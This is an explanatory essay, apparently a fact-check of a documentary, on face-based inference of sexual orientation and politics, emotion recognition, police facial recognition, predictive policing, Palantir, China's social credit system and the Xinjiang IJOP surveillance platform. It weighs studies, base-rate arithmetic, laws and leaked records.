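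Leuner partly answered this objection with controls. The AUC barely changed when he balanced the men's photographs so that half of each group had facial hair, and balancing for glasses also made little difference. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, at 0.16 at most. But when he reduced each photograph to a blur of 25 coloured squares, which left no facial features, the AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

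The model may also have partly learned to tell dating sites apart. All the straight people in his data came from one site, while more than 90% of the photographs of gay people he downloaded came from two others that catered only to gay users.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further and masked all but a thin border of background in the photographs. That border alone predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers recording the average brightness of each colour. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang list both this study and Leuner's as successful replications. Both studies support the claim that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but they weaken the claim that the information lies in the shape of the face.

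The original data are also disputed. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports an anonymous reanalysis in which every AUC fell below 0.57 after the critics reshuffled the shared data and selected the photographs again. Gelman had not checked the analysis, and the shared files contained noise added to protect participants. The independent replications make it unlikely that photo selection explains the whole effect, but the figure of 0.81 is less certain than it seemed in 2018.

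Whether a beard or a jawbone reveals someone's traits hardly matters if they have a public dating profile, but it matters a great deal for passport photographs and street cameras, where people do not choose the angle, lighting or background. None of these studies tested such images.

### Political views and personality

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) began with profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Shown one liberal and one conservative, a model identified which was which 72% of the time, and 69% when the two had the same age, gender and ethnicity. People manage about 55%. Predictions based only on head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair were right 59% of the time, so the model was also using other information. However, Kosinski left out about half the users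 of a dating site that supplied pictures, because they had called themselves centrists, chosen another label or said they did not know. Real crowds include many such people, which makes the task harder.

For the later study, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people at an American university. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed make-up and jewellery, shaved, pulled their hair back and relaxed their faces. Predictions from these photographs correlated at 0.22 with political orientation after the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity. This explains about 5% of the differences between people and, by the earlier arithmetic, puts someone on the correct side of the average 57% of the time. When they applied the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13.

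The abstract also gives a correlation of 0.21 for human raters. That was the highest of 15 figures and came from pooling 11 opinions on each of 145 faces. Individual raters' guesses had a correlation of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The standardised photographs are the best evidence that faces themselves carry some political information. The researchers suggest that people may treat someone differently because of their face and so shape their views, that genes or upbringing may affect both faces and views, and that habits such as drinking may leave marks on the face. None of these would make the signal strong. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (2023), a study of Danish political candidates, the model reached 61% accuracy, and heat maps showed that it used areas outside the face as well as the face itself.

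Research that infers personality from faces must also separate what people are like from how they look to others. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) describes a system built to predict first impressions, so that robots can adjust their opening behaviour. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, extracted Big Five scores from photographs of business school graduates and found that the scores predicted careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. This does not prove that the scores measure personality, because employers also react to faces. A firm that screened applicants this way could automate other employers' prejudices.

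Leading chatbots mostly decline to guess from a face whether someone is gay. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image models from Google and OpenAI whether people in AI-generated portraits were gay. Both refused consistently for single faces and more than 90% of the time for pairs. Yet Google's model almost always complied with requests to make a face "look gay" or "look straight", and OpenAI's usually did. Another program could tell the "gay" and "straight" versions apart 83% to 88% of the time. Since the models had started from the same faces, the difference came from stereotypes they had learned.

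### What a positive result means

Suppose that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that a test is right for 80% of the gay men and 80% of the others. It flags 40 gay men and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, so only about 17% of the men it flags are gay. According to Leuner, *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) made the same objection to Wang and Kosinski's classifier. The 80% figure overstates that classifier's accuracy. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.81 means being right about 73% of the time in each group, and the share of flagged men who are gay falls to 13%.

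A stricter cut-off gives a shorter, more accurate list. Wang and Kosinski tested this on 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each. Forty-seven of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, as were nine of the top ten. But the list of ten missed the other 61 gay men.

A state that persecutes gay people might accept either kind of error. In the 80% example, police who investigate the 230 flagged men find four-fifths of the gay men while looking at less than a quarter of the population. They can then use phone searches and informants to work out which of the flagged men are gay, and only their conscience protects the 190 who are straight. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that criminalise same-sex activity, including six where it can carry the death penalty. Kosinski's warning therefore doesn't depend on the test being accurate, though governments also have cheaper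 ways to find gay people. Human Rights Watch documented in 2023 how security forces in the Middle East and North Africa trapped gay people through dating apps.

The same arithmetic undermines another idea in the film even more. Kosinski asks viewers to imagine predicting "with high accuracy" from faces, language and likes that someone will commit a crime. Suppose 10 children in 1,000 will go on to commit a serious violent crime, and a test is right 80% of the time both for them and for the other 990. It will flag eight of the 10 and 198 of the others. About 96% of the flagged children will not go on to commit such a crime, and a school or police force that watches them more closely may harm them.

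Attempts to identify criminals by their faces also have a poor record. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare a Chinese paper that reported doing this from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from facial appearance. Cesare Lombroso, who championed physiognomy in the nineteenth century, claimed that criminals were born with recognisable features, and the Nazis used facial measurements to classify people by race. A model trained on police records is also flawed because it learns whom the police caught and the courts convicted, not who committed crimes.

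Kosinski replies in the film that a claim is not false just because people once made bad arguments for it. His logic is correct, and the laboratory study of political views shows that a small correlation can exist. But his reply is not evidence for the claim, and the evidence on sexual orientation has not separated facial structure from how people present themselves. He offers only a thought experiment about predicting future crime.

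### Reading emotions

In the film, a speaker from a Chinese face-recognition company says its software can detect people's age, sex "and your emotions". Software can label expressions reasonably well. When Kosinski checked the Chinese service Face++ for his 2021 study, its estimates of expression and head position had an average correlation of 0.72 with human judgments. This shows that the software's labels for expressions such as scowls tend to match people's, but not whether it can detect what the person feels.

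*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl when concentrating or confused. A shop or employer that reads every scowl as anger will often be wrong and will miss most anger. Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its public face-analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

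### The surveillance time machine

The film makes a stronger case about identifying people than about guessing their traits. One speaker in Piroddi's transcript warns that cameras, face recognition and government databases will form a "surveillance time machine". If officials took an interest in someone five years from now, the speaker says, they could reconstruct everywhere that person had been and everyone they had met.

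Moscow has come close to this for shorter periods. In 2020 the activist Anna Kuznetsova paid an illegal data seller about $200 for a list of places where the city's cameras had detected her over the previous month. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 face-recognition cameras, although a city law allowed only searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. The network kept its video for 30 days.

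The five-year version remains a warning mainly because of limits on how long data is stored. London's Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the descriptors of passers-by who do not match its watchlist and keeps the video for up to 31 days. But these limits are policies, and a government could extend them without any new technology.

The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites without asking anyone, and police can search the collection for a stranger's face. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought $3.75 million worth of access in September 2025. ICE officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government databases. According to 404 Media, an American technology news site, people cannot refuse a scan and the government may keep the photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen. The site also reported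 a case in which the app gave two different wrong names for the same woman.

British police use live facial recognition more openly, with cameras on vans and signs in the street. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces, received 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The force reports an error rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. For someone an officer has just stopped, the share of alerts that were false is more useful, and it is still low, at about one in 200. In January 2026, the government announced an increase from ten vans to 50.

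The most serious known mistakes have come when detectives investigating a crime ran a poor image through a large database and trusted the result. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after such a search, often without checking alibis or other basic evidence. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. A face search returns people who resemble the suspect, so a witness later picking one of them from a line-up is weaker confirmation than it seems.

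### Predictive policing and Palantir

The film also warns that algorithms used to direct police patrols create a feedback loop, because officers record more crime wherever they patrol and the algorithms use those records to send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) shows mathematically how this can happen. Two districts might have equal crime, but one might start with slightly more recorded offences. If police patrol the district with the higher total and add only the crimes they find there, its lead grows indefinitely. Reports from the public weaken the loop because they add crimes from the other district too.

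Evidence from real systems is mixed. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Brantingham and colleagues published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between predictive and ordinary patrols, though the ordinary patrols may themselves have been biased. Accuracy may be a more basic problem. The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime.

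A speaker in the film says that deporting millions of people requires a lot of intelligence and "that's where Palantir comes in". Palantir combines government databases and makes them searchable. The speaker exaggerates in saying that its software reveals "everything there is to know", but later contracts confirm the company's role in deportation. In April 2025 ICE, which had used Palantir's software for years, ordered a new system called ImmigrationOS for about $30 million to help select people for deportation and track departures. 404 Media reported in January 2026 on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be current. The following month Wired reported that the Department of Homeland Security had agreed terms for purchases of up to $1 billion from Palantir. The company says that its customers control the data and decide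 how to use it.

### Is privacy gone?

Kosinski concludes that people should accept that "privacy is gone" and prepare for what comes next. But laws have already changed what companies do. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois law that requires consent, then shut down its face-recognition system in 2021 and deleted the descriptors of more than a billion people. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States.

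The European Union's AI Act bans several of the practices in the film. Since February 2025, nobody may use faces or other biometric data to sort people by inferred sexual orientation or political opinion, which covers the use Kosinski fears most. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, reading emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

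The law is weaker on identification. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. Searches of stored video face fewer restrictions, and the Act does not apply to national security. Enforcement abroad is also hard. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable. The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so protection depends largely on the state.

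China, which the film presents as having gone furthest in using facial recognition, introduced its own rules in June 2025. Businesses may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. When they rely on consent to process face data, they must generally obtain it separately. They may not put facial recognition devices in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets, and any organisation that stores the face data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The rules restrict landlords and shops more than the state, which may still install cameras in public places to maintain public security.

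## China's social credit system and the surveillance of Xinjiang

The film's account of social control ends with China, shifting within a few sentences from the social credit system to police surveillance in Xinjiang, a region in the northwest. Social credit is a nationwide collection of records, ratings and penalties. It mainly enforces laws and debts, and its rules are largely public. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that selects Xinjiang residents for investigation. Outsiders know about it mainly from procurement notices, a copy of its phone app, former residents and leaked files.

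A speaker in the film says social credit adds a political dimension to financial credit by considering people's criminal records and whether they have criticised the authorities online. All this is "packaged up together to rate you". According to the speaker, people cannot challenge the result and may learn of it only when they try to buy a plane ticket, get a passport or enrol a child in school.

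### What social credit consists of

Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, said in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that "social credit system" refers to many different systems. One is the People's Bank of China's database of personal loans and repayments, which resembles credit records elsewhere. The central bank recently offered to stop displaying overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) if borrowers repaid them by the end of March 2026.

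Government agencies also keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the rules in their field. Other agencies may then add their own penalties. In *Untrustworthy*, Daum gives the example of a company that sells tainted food and later has trouble getting permission to trade securities.

Regulators rate companies too, mostly to decide how closely to inspect them. In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee, then an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, describes a plan to grade companies from A to D. He notes that the technology company Alibaba had the highest possible rating in Zhejiang province while the central government was cracking down on it for monopolistic behaviour. In 2026 the government announced common rules for such ratings, partly to help small companies get loans, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation*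 (2026).

Local scoring trials come closest to the film's description. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from a Stanford research centre, counts local systems in 19 of about 330 cities. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, while Rongcheng deducted them for littering and jaywalking. Chinese official media criticised many of the trials, and by 2019 the central government was saying that cities could not use scores to punish people. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says few people use them.

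### The court blacklist

The speaker's plane ticket example appears to refer to the blacklist of people who defy court judgments, which the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013. Daum calls such travel bans "essentially unique" to this list.

The process begins when someone loses an ordinary lawsuit and does not pay what the court ordered, such as a loan repayment. The winner asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court sends the debtor a notice that should include a warning about the blacklist. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains that debtors who fail to pay can be listed only if they have also acted dishonestly, for instance by hiding assets.

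The court then publishes the debtor's name and part of their identity number online. It also restricts their travel and spending, which it may do even to debtors who are not on the blacklist. *Restriction on High-level Consumption in China* (Li, 2019) lists bans on flights, soft berths on ordinary trains and the fastest class of high-speed train. Debtors also may not buy property or pay high fees for private schools. A listing for hiding assets normally lasts two years, but a court should remove debtors within three working days of payment.

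By July 2019 courts had blacklisted more than 14.5 million people, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). They had also blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets and nearly 6 million of train tickets. The ticket figures count attempts, and one person may have tried many times. Courts added 2.457 million debtors to the blacklist in 2024, as GMT8 Press reports, and annual additions fell for the first time in a decade. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports a further fall in 2025.

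Enforcement has gaps. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu who illegally bought plane and high-speed rail tickets, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him, and his case is one of those the Supreme People's Court publicised. A system that tracked everyone's movements and spending would have stopped him much earlier.

### Ratings, notice and appeals

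China has no national score that combines a person's finances, criminal record and opinions. Brussee and Daum both found no such score in the social credit system's founding plans. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* suggests that translation may have contributed to the myth, because English texts often translate the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring".

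The phrase "packaged up together" is still partly right because the government does combine records. In *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, told the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, to compile complete credit records. Agencies must share their data unless there is a reason not to. In April 2026 the NDRC and other departments published a new catalogue of 13 categories of data and a list of 14 penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026). An official may therefore see many facts about someone in one place, even though they aren't combined into a single score.

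The 2025 guidelines also forbid the use of private or "non-credit" information in ratings of individuals, which should exclude their opinions. But critics can still end up on a blacklist, because if a court or the police punish someone for speech, that punishment can become a credit record like any other. Daum asks whether the problem is then social credit or the laws that restrict speech, though the distinction may not matter much to someone barred from flying.

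Two cases show the danger of the court blacklist. The journalist Liu Hu could not buy plane tickets after he lost a defamation case over his reporting. In 2016, the lawyer Li Xiaolin discovered on a work trip that he could not buy a ticket home. The researcher Maya Wang recounted in 2017 that a court had ordered him to apologise in another case and considered his apology insincere because he had dated it 1 April. The speaker likewise describes people who learn they have been listed only when they try to travel.

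Officials have also blacklisted people for conduct unrelated to debt. ChinAI's *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?* discusses a teacher blacklisted for beating pupils with textbooks, a case that set off a public debate in China.

The speaker's other examples need qualification. Courts can bar debtors from leaving the country, but the police have long used separate powers to refuse passports to dissidents and minorities. The school restriction concerns fees, and China Daily reports that one court's measure in Hebei province applied only to expensive private schools and was not meant to deprive debtors' children of an education.

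The claim that people cannot challenge a listing was too strong even in 2019, because since 2017 court rules had let debtors apply for a correction and ask a higher court to review a refusal. In December 2020 the State Council set wider limits in its *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (translated by DigiChina, 2020). An agency must have a legal basis for a blacklist, tell people why it intends to list them and answer their objections. It must also keep the punishment in proportion to the offence and explain how people can get off the list.

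The *Administrative Measures for Credit Repair*, in force since 1 April 2026, give people and companies a right to apply to have old records removed. *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the international law firm CMS, explains how this works for companies. A warning or small fine stays public for up to three months, a large fine for three months to a year, and a serious matter such as a revoked licence for one to three years. A company that has corrected its conduct can apply once the minimum period has passed, and it should get an answer within 10 working days, or 20 in a complex case.

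This procedure helps people who accept that they did wrong. Someone who says the original punishment was unjust must still persuade the authorities or a court, and Daum points out that China lacks independent courts. A national law could set firmer limits, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the draft as not enacted in January 2026, more than three years after the government published it.

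China's social credit system makes little use of artificial intelligence. In *China's digital paradox*, Brussee describes the system as fragmented and almost entirely run by people using simple digital tools.

### How the Xinjiang platform works

The film's claim about Xinjiang has much stronger support. A speaker says the IJOP has been "spitting out lists of names" of people for political re-education. The speaker, who mentions a report on the camps that "we just released", appears to work for Human Rights Watch, which published such a report in September 2018.

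Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, explained the IJOP in more detail. The organisation had obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with the system, and the German security company Cure53 reverse engineered it. The researchers could reconstruct many of the app's forms, menus and instructions. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not see how the central system analysed data.

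The platform received data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones. It also drew on records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials added details through the app during home visits and street checks, including a person's blood type, car colour and height to the centimetre. The platform linked all this to each person's identity card number.

The facts that then triggered an alert included a phone disappearing from the network, a long stay abroad and someone buying petrol for a car registered to another person. Officials also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which can bypass censorship. The app prompted officers to investigate some people merely because a relative had a new phone number. Most triggers did not explicitly involve religion or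 ethnicity, but some concerned peaceful religious acts such as donating to a mosque.

When a household used an "unusual" amount of electricity, the platform sent an officer an alert with the dates and the meter reading. The officer visited, asked why and chose an answer from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation", then decided whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, where the platform could recognise people by their cards, phones or faces, the app's code gave three possible instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

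Former residents described the consequences to Human Rights Watch. A man the report calls Alim moved freely for a week after being released from several weeks in detention, then set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to stay away from public places and explained that "they update the list every day". Another man's family believed the police had sent him to a camp because they found WhatsApp on his phone, although the family had supplied a receipt showing that the phone was bought abroad.

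### What the leaks showed

The app showed what officers had to investigate but not how many people they detained. Some of those numbers came from the China Cables, a set of leaked classified documents from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published on 24 November 2019, the day after the film's premiere. According to one bulletin, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. The speaker's phrase "lists of names" was therefore accurate.

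In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed the Aksu List, a leaked record of more than 2,000 people from one prefecture who were detained after the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flagged them. Only about 10% of the entries gave terrorism or extremism as a reason for detention. One woman was listed as having links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.

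The Xinjiang Police Files, published in May 2022, came from hacked police computers and included more than 2,800 photographs of detainees. Using the files, the researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that the authorities had held over 12% of adults in Konasheher county in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that arbitrary detention in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate the findings.

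### The Chinese government's reply

The Chinese government says its policies responded to a real terrorist threat. Attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2014, and the government said in a March 2019 paper that it had since arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang. Officials described the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. China dismissed the China Cables as fabricated and said the UN office had relied on disinformation.

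The attacks gave police a reason to look for terrorists, but they do not explain why officers had to investigate electricity bills or relatives' phone numbers, and the Aksu List gives other reasons for most detentions. Several independent sets of documents also match former detainees' accounts, so wholesale fabrication is unlikely.

By 2021 visiting journalists saw fewer checkpoints and less razor wire, but many detainees had gone from camps to prisons. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging about 540,000 people from 2017 to 2021, including people charged with ordinary crimes. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said many problematic laws and policies were still in place. The main leaked police records date from 2017 and 2018, so they cannot show how officers use the platform in 2026.

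### Thirteen million, and up to a million

The film's figure of 13 million matches Human Rights Watch's number for Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, the people targeted by the crackdown. It is not the number of people in camps. It is also too low as a count of people under surveillance because, judging by the app, the IJOP collected data on everyone in the region, which had nearly 26 million residents in 2020. The film's speaker also lists the Hui among Turkic Muslims, but most Hui speak Chinese rather than a Turkic language.

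Another speaker says the UN was reporting that "between 200,000 and one million" Uyghurs had disappeared into camps. In August 2018 a UN committee on racial discrimination cited outside estimates ranging from tens of thousands to more than a million. The committee had not counted detainees itself and regretted that China published no figures. The upper figure came from a leaked table of detainees and extrapolation from a few interviews, so it was credible but uncertain when the film came out.

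The later police files make the estimate of about a million detainees more plausible. In Konasheher county, the authorities held 12% of adults. If Xinjiang had about nine million Turkic Muslim adults and the authorities held the same share of them, the total would be about 1.1 million. But Konasheher's rate may be too high for the whole region, because the county is heavily Uyghur and lies in the south, where the crackdown was especially severe. The 12% also includes prisoners.

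### Foreign companies

CETC, a Chinese state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP, and one of its subsidiaries developed the app. American companies supplied other technology used in the surveillance. Thermo Fisher Scientific sold DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police while they were collecting samples from the population.

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported, after examining leaked emails and other documents, that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. One of its examples was Landasoft, a Chinese company that had sold IBM's i2 police software and copied it as the basis for a system that marked hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. Companies that replied to the AP said they had followed export controls and other laws.

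The film presents Google's Dragonfly project, a censored search engine for China, as a current threat. But in July 2019, four months before the premiere, a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

### Rules, searches and police labour

Some of the control in Xinjiang depended on AI, especially the cameras that recognised faces and number plates. The methods used to flag people seem to have been simpler. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP worked through "simple conditional statements", such as an instruction to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Such a rule needs good records but no machine learning. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis, but the Landasoft documents suggest that the police wanted more than basic rules.

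The platform also needed a lot of human work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and monitor residents. Police plugged phones into scanners at roadblocks. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and one official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard for the IJOP that their eyes were red.

The system's crude rules did not make it less dangerous, because Xinjiang's police could detain people without proving a case in court. A rule that flags thousands of harmless people would be useless to a police force that had to prove its cases. The system also had less information than the film's picture of total surveillance implies. When an identity card disappeared from the records, the app instructed an officer to find out why, and the officer could select from a menu that the card's owner was already in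 political education.
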